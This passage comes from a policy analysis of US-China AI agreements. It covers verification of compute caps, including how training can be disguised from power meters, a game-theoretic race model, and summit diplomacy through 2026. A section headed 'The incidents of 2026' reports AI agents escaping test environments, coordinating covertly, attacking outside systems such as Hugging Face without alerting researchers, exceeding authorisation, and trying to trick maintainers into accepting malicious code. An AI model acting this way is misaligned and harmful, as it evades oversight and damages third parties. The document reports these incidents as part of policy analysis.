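- Secure devices that sit beside each chip and monitor its work would take two to five years.

Scher and Thiergart think verification of many AI agreements is likely feasible, even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can make up for immature technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors read its code does not need a special chip to prove what the code does. But the trade-off between transparency and security is severe here, since the code may be among the country's most valuable secrets. They also assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those conditions are very different from those of a minimal agreement between two governments that distrust each other.

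*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification. The first uses security features built into the chips. The second uses separate equipment to intercept data passing between chips, and the third uses separate equipment to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

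Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually be confident in such a system. For now, only the three layers based on people are close to ready, and how well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would suit a compute cap much better than a rule about what happens in a small experiment.

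Work published in 2026 has made some of the technical layers more plausible. During training, chips alternate between heavy computation and a pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

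These are strong results for a device that reveals so little about the model. But they come from simulated power data, the meter also reacts to other work with a similar rhythm, and someone has to know about a data centre to install a meter there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, warning that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and that nobody has systematically tested whether methods for classifying a chip's work withstand deliberate evasion.

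Real measurements are starting to appear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, although a single chip is much simpler than a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. This works only for computers that a country has declared, so finding hidden ones still depends on spies, whistleblowers and people who track chips.

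### Are simple lines cheap to verify?

Two of the simplest lines in the table depend on what people and machines do inside a laboratory or a command post. The compute cap is more complicated, because it needs a number and a definition of what counts as one training run, but it is the easiest of the four to check from outside.

Nuclear weapons offer a parallel. A state could promise not to turn nuclear material into weapons, or not to produce the material at all. The first promise is closer to what other countries fear, and it leaves civilian nuclear power alone. But Coe and Vaynman point out that weapons work is quick and small in scale, could be done at many military bases, and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants, so inspectors can check it while learning much less about the country's defences. American and Soviet negotiators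 faced a similar problem when they argued over inspections for a nuclear test ban.

The claim that bright lines need little inspection is therefore only partly true of the compute cap. It is true of the other three mainly in the sense that governments may decide not to inspect. Skipping inspection is reasonable if neither side wants to do what the line forbids. It is much riskier for automated AI development, where one side could gain a lot by cheating and the other might not notice.

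A cap could become harder to verify over time. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may eventually have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Better algorithms also make small sites more useful. Inspectors would then have to visit more places and learn more secrets to be as confident as before.

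The time available to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. In the model, rivals can sustain a pause as long as neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter secret work than it gains from cooperating. If the world's supply of compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which development paused, so the other side has less time to notice and react. In one example, cooperation remains possible for just under 19 months. The figure depends on the assumptions, but if compute keeps growing, two governments that agree to a pause would have to accept closer inspection as time goes on, or limit the supply of chips as well.

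## Do Washington and Beijing share a fear of losing control of AI?

The case for minimal agreements rests partly on the idea that both governments fear an AI disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its argument about the race to superintelligence on the same idea.

Americans who favour a race to superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they imply a race would be extremely dangerous, because a system able to defeat any army could also overpower the country that built it. A decisive advantage is likely only if the technology improves too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere. Developers would then also have little time to work out how to control it, and the pressure of a race would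 lead them to put less effort into doing so.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that the rival might attack the project before it succeeds, and that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could use it to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing if the other races, but does better by holding back if the other holds back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but they lack confidence in each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

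### The race in numbers

Suppose winning the race is worth +10 to a state, losing it −10, and mutual restraint 0. Loss of control is worth −100 to each state, whichever of them caused it. Racing leads to loss of control with probability *q*, and *q* is the same whether one state races or both. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

A state that races while its rival holds back wins unless it loses control, so its expected payoff is:

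(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × (−100) = 10 − 110*q*

Holding back as well would give it a payoff of 0. So restraint is the better response only if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and mutual restraint is stable only if both states estimate that *q* is above this threshold.

If its rival races, a state expects a payoff of −100*q* from racing too and −10 − 90*q* from holding back. Racing is better by 10 × (1 − *q*), which is positive unless disaster is certain (*q* = 1). Even a very frightened government would race if it were sure its rival was racing, because in this example its own restraint would not make the disaster any less likely.

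Restraint is the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than (1 − *q*) / 10*q*. The table gives the results for four values of *q*.

| Believed chance of loss of control | Racing while the rival holds back | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | No level is enough |
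| 10% | −1 | −19 | −10 | 90% |
| 15% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −15 | 57% |
| 30% | −23 | −37 | −30 | 23% |

This agrees with what Katzke and Futerman say about verification. The more a state fears a race, the less confidence it needs in its rival, so imperfect checks might be enough. But at 10 per cent, just above the threshold, the state has to be almost certain of its rival.

### If one side is less afraid

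Suppose one government puts *q* at 5 per cent and the other at 15 per cent. The less worried government is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The more worried one is in a trust dilemma, so it would hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. It can't, so both race. By their own estimates, they end up at −5 and −15, when mutual restraint would have given each of them 0.

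Inspections might help here, but reassurance would not, because the less worried government would take advantage of a rival it trusted. The cheater gets −5 if its rival notices the breach in time to race on equal terms, and 4.5 if not. The less worried government would therefore keep an agreement if it expected its rival to notice at least 47 per cent of breaches in time. A minimal agreement without inspections is unlikely to achieve that detection rate.

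Governments in the example also have a reason to exaggerate their fear, because a worried rival is more likely to hold back if it thinks the other side is worried too. Public statements of concern are therefore weaker evidence of fear than actions that require a government to give something up.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, especially how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. If winning is valued at 50, the threshold rises from 9 to 33 per cent. If losing control is valued at −1,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and both governments in the example would be willing to hold back despite their disagreement. Katzke and Futerman write that both countries would prefer restraint if the danger is "non-negligible". That is true only if the countries care far more about survival than about winning, since the 5 per cent risk in the example was hardly negligible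 but still not enough. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the value of winning and the risk rise together, because the sudden leap that would make winning so valuable would also make control harder.

The decision to race also depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, it builds superintelligence. In the race above, if losing to the rival also counts as a loss of 100, the 9 per cent threshold stays the same. But a government that sees a 15 per cent chance of losing control now needs to be 88 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 57 per cent.

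Finally, two projects may be more dangerous than one. If each project carries a separate risk of *q*, a government that puts *q* above 10 per cent does better to hold back even when its rival races. If one government puts *q* at 5 per cent and the other at 15 per cent, the more worried government would hold back and the other would race alone.

### China's official documents

Governments don't publish their estimates of *q*, so the evidence has to come from what they write and do. Beijing has written more about loss of control than Washington. Its main documents on the subject are three versions of a safety framework from TC260, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.

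According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 version of TC260's framework already included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In 2025 TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025).

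The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), presents loss of control as a closer danger. TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond their control. It wants to develop shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. But TC260 also fears falling behind. It calls innovation and development the first priority, and counts other countries' export controls as a security risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips.

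President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and he repeated the point at the White House on 24 September. This commits him to little, since few leaders would argue the opposite.

China's rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are more specific. In May 2026 regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. They also said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's fuller version of the same Reuters report, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These measures suggest that officials take loss of control seriously as an engineering and regulatory problem,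 but not that they consider superintelligence too dangerous to build.

The Chinese foreign ministry's reaction to a proposed slowdown is harder to interpret. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The Chinese phrase he used for "fear-mongering" was closer to "spreading threat narratives" (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026)).

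Guo may have thought the danger was exaggerated. But Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and had asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had a trust problem too, since he did not want the United States to slow down while China sped up. Beijing could have shared his fear of AI and still rejected a proposal that would keep China behind.

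When asked about the slowdown again on 15 September, Guo took a different tone. He said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. That may well be true of experts, but it doesn't show what the two presidents believe.

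### Trump's view

President Trump has talked about AI mainly as something to win. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that he compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming.

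In the race game, he puts a high value on winning and a low probability, *q*, on disaster, and both favour racing. The size of the American lead matters too. A government with even odds of winning prefers mutual restraint to a race at any *q* above zero. If it thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, it prefers the race as long as *q* is below about 5 per cent. A leader who believes his country is far ahead and the danger is small therefore has little reason to want even a perfectly verified pause.

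Trump has sometimes sounded more open to rules. On 13 September he said "we can set guardrails", according to etnet's Chinese-language report, though he thought negative forces were exaggerating the problem. At the UN he promised to be "very careful" and said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if necessary. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", VOA reported.

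He made such remarks both before and after the UN speech, so they don't show a clear change of mind. They are also vague about what he wants to guard against. The threat of prosecution may deter companies from carelessness and criminals from misusing a model, but prosecutors can do little about a system that nobody can stop.

The Trump administration has gone further in private than Trump has in public. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ!" The same week, Bessent said that Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

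*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, which is a further reason to doubt that the two governments see the situation in the same way. If so, Beijing may want to keep up in AI generally without aiming for the prize assumed in the race game. Katzke and Futerman consider that a less dangerous kind of competition, but it also means their model may describe one rival better than the other.

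### The incidents of 2026

Loss of control became less hypothetical in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes what is evidently the same attack without naming the companies. More than 1,200 agents coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems in order to pass a test. None alerted a researcher, and the developer noticed nothing until one of the targets began to track the attack.

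Similar reports followed. 曹 (2026), in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, summarised several of them:

- Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests of their hacking ability.
- Meta confirmed that one of its models had altered a company's internal systems during an evaluation.
- The UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 10 of them the models went beyond what they were authorised to do, with 19 violations in all. In the worst case, a model tried to trick the people who maintained a software project into accepting malicious code.

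In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the limits of a test environment at the British institute, according to The Straits Times. The problem is therefore not limited to American companies.

These incidents are stronger evidence that safeguards fail than that humans are about to lose control permanently. Hugging Face fought off the July attack using a Chinese open model, after the safeguards on American models hindered its response. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divides loss of control into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The −100 in the race game represents strict loss of control, and the July attack fell far short of that. But the attack shows that a developer can fail to notice what its own systems are doing, which is a reason to set *q* higher than before.

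On 1 September, Wang Lihong of China's Cyberspace Administration called for particular vigilance against models that leave their test environments and attack real systems. TC260 included such cases in its new framework, without naming any company. Wang and TC260 mainly drew lessons for developers and regulators from these cases. In Washington, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August to ask how the companies had monitored their models and whether the models had got around the controls.

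Chinese commentators made the link to diplomacy more openly. 曹 presented the incidents as proof that cooperation was the only way out, and quoted a columnist's appeal for China and the United States to build safeguards together. In a more restrained Xinhua commentary, *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of the state research institute CAICT wrote that safety measures had fallen behind, but that the incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control. In its own tests, CAICT had found that some leading models would attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu wanted countries to share their experience of handling incidents and to consider testing models together.

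The leaders were less explicit. The Hugging Face attack may well have influenced Bessent's proposal, two months later, to share news of incidents. But neither he nor Trump nor Xi mentioned the attack in the September remarks described above. The incidents probably made it easier to talk, but neither government gave them as a reason for doing so.

### Which fear do the governments act on?

"AI risk" can mean at least three things to a government, and each calls for a different policy. A government that feared losing control of AI would restrain its own developers and hope that its rival's safety research succeeded. If it mainly feared terrorists using AI, it would restrict access to dangerous models, and could work with its rival on this without slowing its own AI development. If it feared its rival taking the lead, it would build faster and keep chips and research to itself.

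American policy fits the last of these best. Trump has promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". Even after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff reported.

China's behaviour is more mixed. Its rules for agents address loss of control, at least in everyday products, but news reports of the rules describe no limit on how capable a model may be. According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests at the September summit included looser American chip controls. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, a warning that largely reflects fear of a rival's AI.

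Fear of terrorists seems to have had less influence on either side, although it would be the easiest to share. Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. But Chinese companies continue to promote models that anyone can download and modify. These models help defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, but also make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists.

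One or both governments may still fear losing control. In the race game, even a government that puts *q* at 30 per cent races if it expects its rival to race. Whether a government offers to stop if its rival stops, and accepts inspections to prove it, is a better test of fear than whether it races. Trump's wish to leave AI where it is suggests that Washington would not make that offer. Xi's appeals for human control and global cooperation are more consistent with such an offer, but do not amount to one.

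The two governments have a reason to cooperate even if they disagree about *q*. Shao Pengming, a scholar at Shenzhen Technology University whom 曹 interviewed, pointed out that when an AI agent breaks into another country's systems, the victim may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. Even a government confident that it can control AI would not want its rival to retaliate for something an escaped agent had done. This is a good argument for notifying each other of incidents, as Bessent proposed. But the two governments could agree to exchange this information without prohibiting anything.

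## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments discussed the risks of AI at two meetings under President Biden and three summits under President Trump. Those talks produced one written prohibition, which covers only nuclear weapons.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department. China's delegation included people from technology ministries, but its leader ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his main job was relations with the United States.

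The agendas did not match either. The Americans wanted to talk about the dangers of advanced AI and complained that China was misusing the technology. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In their separate summaries of the meeting, called *readouts*, both governments said the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which doesn't prohibit anything specific. Neither leader signed anything, but the two governments had published the same rule at the same time.

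The policy analysts Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander think the Lima agreement was a smaller achievement than it looks. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when to announce the policy, not the policy itself. The American record fits that view well. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the country gave up nothing in Lima. The Chinese record is harder to judge because Beijing publishes very little about how it commands its nuclear forces. China probably had no plan to hand the decision to software, but nobody outside its government can be sure.

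One reply is that a public statement by both leaders still makes it harder to change course later. If a government announced that software would now share in the launch decision, its rival, allies and domestic opponents could all cite the earlier promise against it.

This argument is reasonable for open reversals but weaker for secret ones. A government that secretly automated its command system would face no consequences until somebody found out, and outsiders have almost no way to check. The consequences also fall mainly on the person who made the promise. Biden left office two months after Lima, and Trump could have dropped the commitment with little harm to himself. The broader rule that Trump's Treasury Secretary described in November 2026 would include nuclear launch, which suggests that the commitment survived the change of president.

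### Beijing, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bessent said around that time that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to put American practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", which sounds more like setting terms than bargaining over a shared rule.

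The two presidents' only agreement on AI was to talk again. A few days later, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), which described both as worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that these would be the first such talks under Trump. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI in May. The advanced chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were not reaching buyers there.

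Specialists who studied the summit were mostly unimpressed. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". Washington got a list of deals, Beijing got a doctrine, and each meant something different by stability. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) observed that the White House had adopted Xi's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". The same problem of shared wording with different meanings returned when the two governments talked about human control of AI.

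### Washington, September 2026

The promised dialogue took place four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They talked mainly about trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

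China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and said it took place within the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Yicai's *双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). The Geneva format had evidently lapsed, and the two governments had restarted talks through a different channel.

The new channel solved the problem of mismatched delegations. Bessent and He are both senior enough to speak for their presidents, and they already knew each other from talks on tariffs. But both are economic officials, and the channel may suffer when the trade talks it depends on go badly.

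Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. The following night, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and to open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

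The Chinese terms match these closely. The caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, lists a channel for incidents, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a next round in November. The main difference is that the caption keeps the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, while the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported. Four days after the summit, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)), which suggests that it cared about the benefits at least as much as the risks.

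The September agreement prohibits nothing. It also leaves out most of what an incident channel would need to work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, the public still had no information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the alert channel as something the next round of talks would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides would share their methods for testing AI systems.

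Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought even these limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He told a panel that any cooperation is difficult because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). His view is more pessimistic than the claim that rivals can agree only on bright lines, since the September results did not include one.

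### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Public accounts of what they agreed about AI describe different things.

Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day, when he said that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters at the White House on the same day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) puts "minimum guardrails" in quotation marks in its opening paragraph without saying who used the phrase. It is the weakest of the accounts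 and doesn't establish that the two sides agreed on that wording. The Chinese readout refers to human control in general.

| Account | Wording | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, 20 November | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Starting a major operation on the decision of software alone |
| Trump, 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | Nothing specific |
| BigGo Finance, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | Nothing specific |
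| Chinese readout, as Xinhua reported it | Both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control" | Nothing specific |

Trump's other remarks after the summit suggest that he was thinking more about companies than armies. In Frudd's account, he did not mention weapons when he told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

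The Chinese foreign ministry's readout mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. It pledged more cooperation on AI and drug control, and Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding, so the only source for it is what one American official said on television.

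Perhaps Xi did agree to a military rule in the meeting and his officials preferred not to publish it. The Chinese readout does not contradict Bessent, since a government that keeps AI under human control would presumably do so in war too. But Xi had already called for human control of AI in July and again in September, so the readout added no new commitment. Bessent's version also resembled existing American policy. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each government may only have described its existing position and noticed that the two overlapped, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander think happened in 2024.

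The reply about the consequences of reversal is much weaker here than it was for the nuclear rule. In 2024 both leaders endorsed the same sentence, but in 2026 nobody can quote Xi as promising to keep AI from running major military operations. If China's armed forces later let software run one, Beijing could say it had never agreed to Bessent's wording.

Even that wording leaves a lot open. Besides the gap between "any" military decision and "major" actions, Bessent said in the same interview that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved (The Straits Times). Suppose a general approves an attack on an enemy's air defences, and a thousand drones then spend two days choosing and destroying targets by themselves. This would satisfy the rule about launching, because a human was involved at the launch, but it would break a rule that humans must take part in any military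 decision.

### After the summit

By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (TechRadar). Their best chance to do so was probably the second round of the AI dialogue, which both sides had confirmed for 27 November, according to a 21 November report in United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By 4 December, there was no public report that the round had taken place.

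That does not prove the round failed, because the two governments may have met quietly or moved the date. According to United Daily News, they had agreed in September only to meet again in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would still be on time by that standard, though not by the White House's. But the trade talks that include the AI dialogue ran into trouble that week. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20 per cent on China, and the next day the Chinese commerce ministry asked it to return to dialogue (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). If the tariffs delayed the AI talks, that would be a real drawback of having put them in the trade channel.

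That month China signed a joint statement with the Netherlands in which the two foreign ministers supported international rules for the military use of AI and a role for the United Nations (El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026)). So Beijing is willing to put its views on military AI in writing. But the statement supports making rules and contains none itself, and the Netherlands is not competing with China for the lead in AI. The statement shows that general language is easy to sign, but not that China would have signed Bessent's sentence.

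Trump and Xi should have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami, where they plan to meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها* (2026). Publishing one sentence on military operations in both readouts would bring the Shenzhen understanding up to the 2024 standard.

### Chips and autonomous weapons

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule increases scrutiny of exports to several other countries and limits Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also the official who announced the understanding with China.

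Bessent saw no contradiction, since he regards the military understanding as separate from the AI race. The chip rule breaks no agreement, because the two countries have never agreed on anything about chips in their talks on AI risk. But Washington tightened its chip controls less than two months after agreeing to the dialogue, which shows how little the understandings have affected the competition.

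Beijing accepted the language on AI anyway, but this is weak evidence that it gave up little by doing so, because China had other reasons to keep the summit friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needed to stop the run of new export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new rule, but on 24 November it suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States for another two months. A government in that position might accept an inconvenient sentence about AI to protect something it values more.

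Both armed forces also continued to automate. On 30 September, five days after the White House published its plan for a dialogue, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones (Frudd). Kitsch Liao says China's armed forces want AI so they can act faster than their adversaries, which suggests that they are automating too. Neither government has publicly cancelled or altered a programme because of what the presidents said in Shenzhen.

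They may not have needed to, because an army can make its weapons almost fully autonomous and still have a person approve each operation before it starts, as in the example of the thousand drones. The autonomous command would contradict Bessent's rule only if the rule required humans to take part in every military decision, and no official has defended that reading in detail.

A change in American law would be better evidence that the United States meant to bind itself. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has passed neither, and they did not result from the Shenzhen summit, which came five months later.

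### Did the lines widen or become vaguer?

The table applies the same four questions to all five meetings. The September row includes the talks in New York that prepared the summit.

| Meeting | Was anything prohibited? | Was it written down? | Can anyone check it? | Did either side change what it was doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No | No joint text | Nothing to check | No; no second round under Biden |
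| Lima, November 2024 | Yes: leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | Yes, in both readouts | Hardly, since the evidence is inside nuclear command systems | Not the United States; no visible change in China |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | Nothing signed on AI; Beijing confirmed plans for a dialogue | Only whether talks follow | Yes, slightly: talks began in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | No | Yes, in a White House fact sheet and similar Chinese terms | Partly: each side sees the alerts it receives, but not the incidents its rival keeps quiet | The two sides prepared another round; no sign that the channel is working |
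| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to Bessent, yes: autonomous AI in major military actions | Not the military rule | No agreed definition to check against | No visible change |

The nuclear rule of 2024 is the only entry with both a prohibition and a published text from each side. Bessent's rule covers far more, because armies at war decide on major operations every week, while presidents may never have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It therefore needs clearer definitions than the nuclear rule, but it has none, and only one of the two governments has stated it.

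Two cases are not enough to establish that this always happens. The subject matter is a more likely explanation than the change of American administration between them. Both governments could give up software that launches nuclear weapons without changing any plan they have admitted to, but a precise rule on "major military actions" would require them to decide which of their new weapons it covers. Trump's administration may care less than Biden's about agreed wording, but it published a fact sheet in September, so it could produce a text when it wanted one.

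The record gives limited support to the claim that bright lines come first and broader measures follow. A narrow ban came before a wider understanding and a channel for incidents. But the topic changed from meeting to meeting, from nuclear weapons in 2024 to misuse by terrorists, then incidents, then military operations. The later understandings did not build on the text of the first, and the 2026 dialogue grew out of trade talks unrelated to the nuclear rule.

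The record gives less support to the claim that bright lines are the easiest agreement to reach. After their September 2026 summit, the two governments published closely matching terms for exchanging information, but after their summit two months later they published no shared text for a simple ban. It is not publicly known whether they tried to write one, and the agreement on information exchange is a limited success because the channel may not exist yet. Still, if a plain prohibition were always the easiest thing for rivals to put in writing, the summits should have produced matching text on a ban rather than on information exchange.

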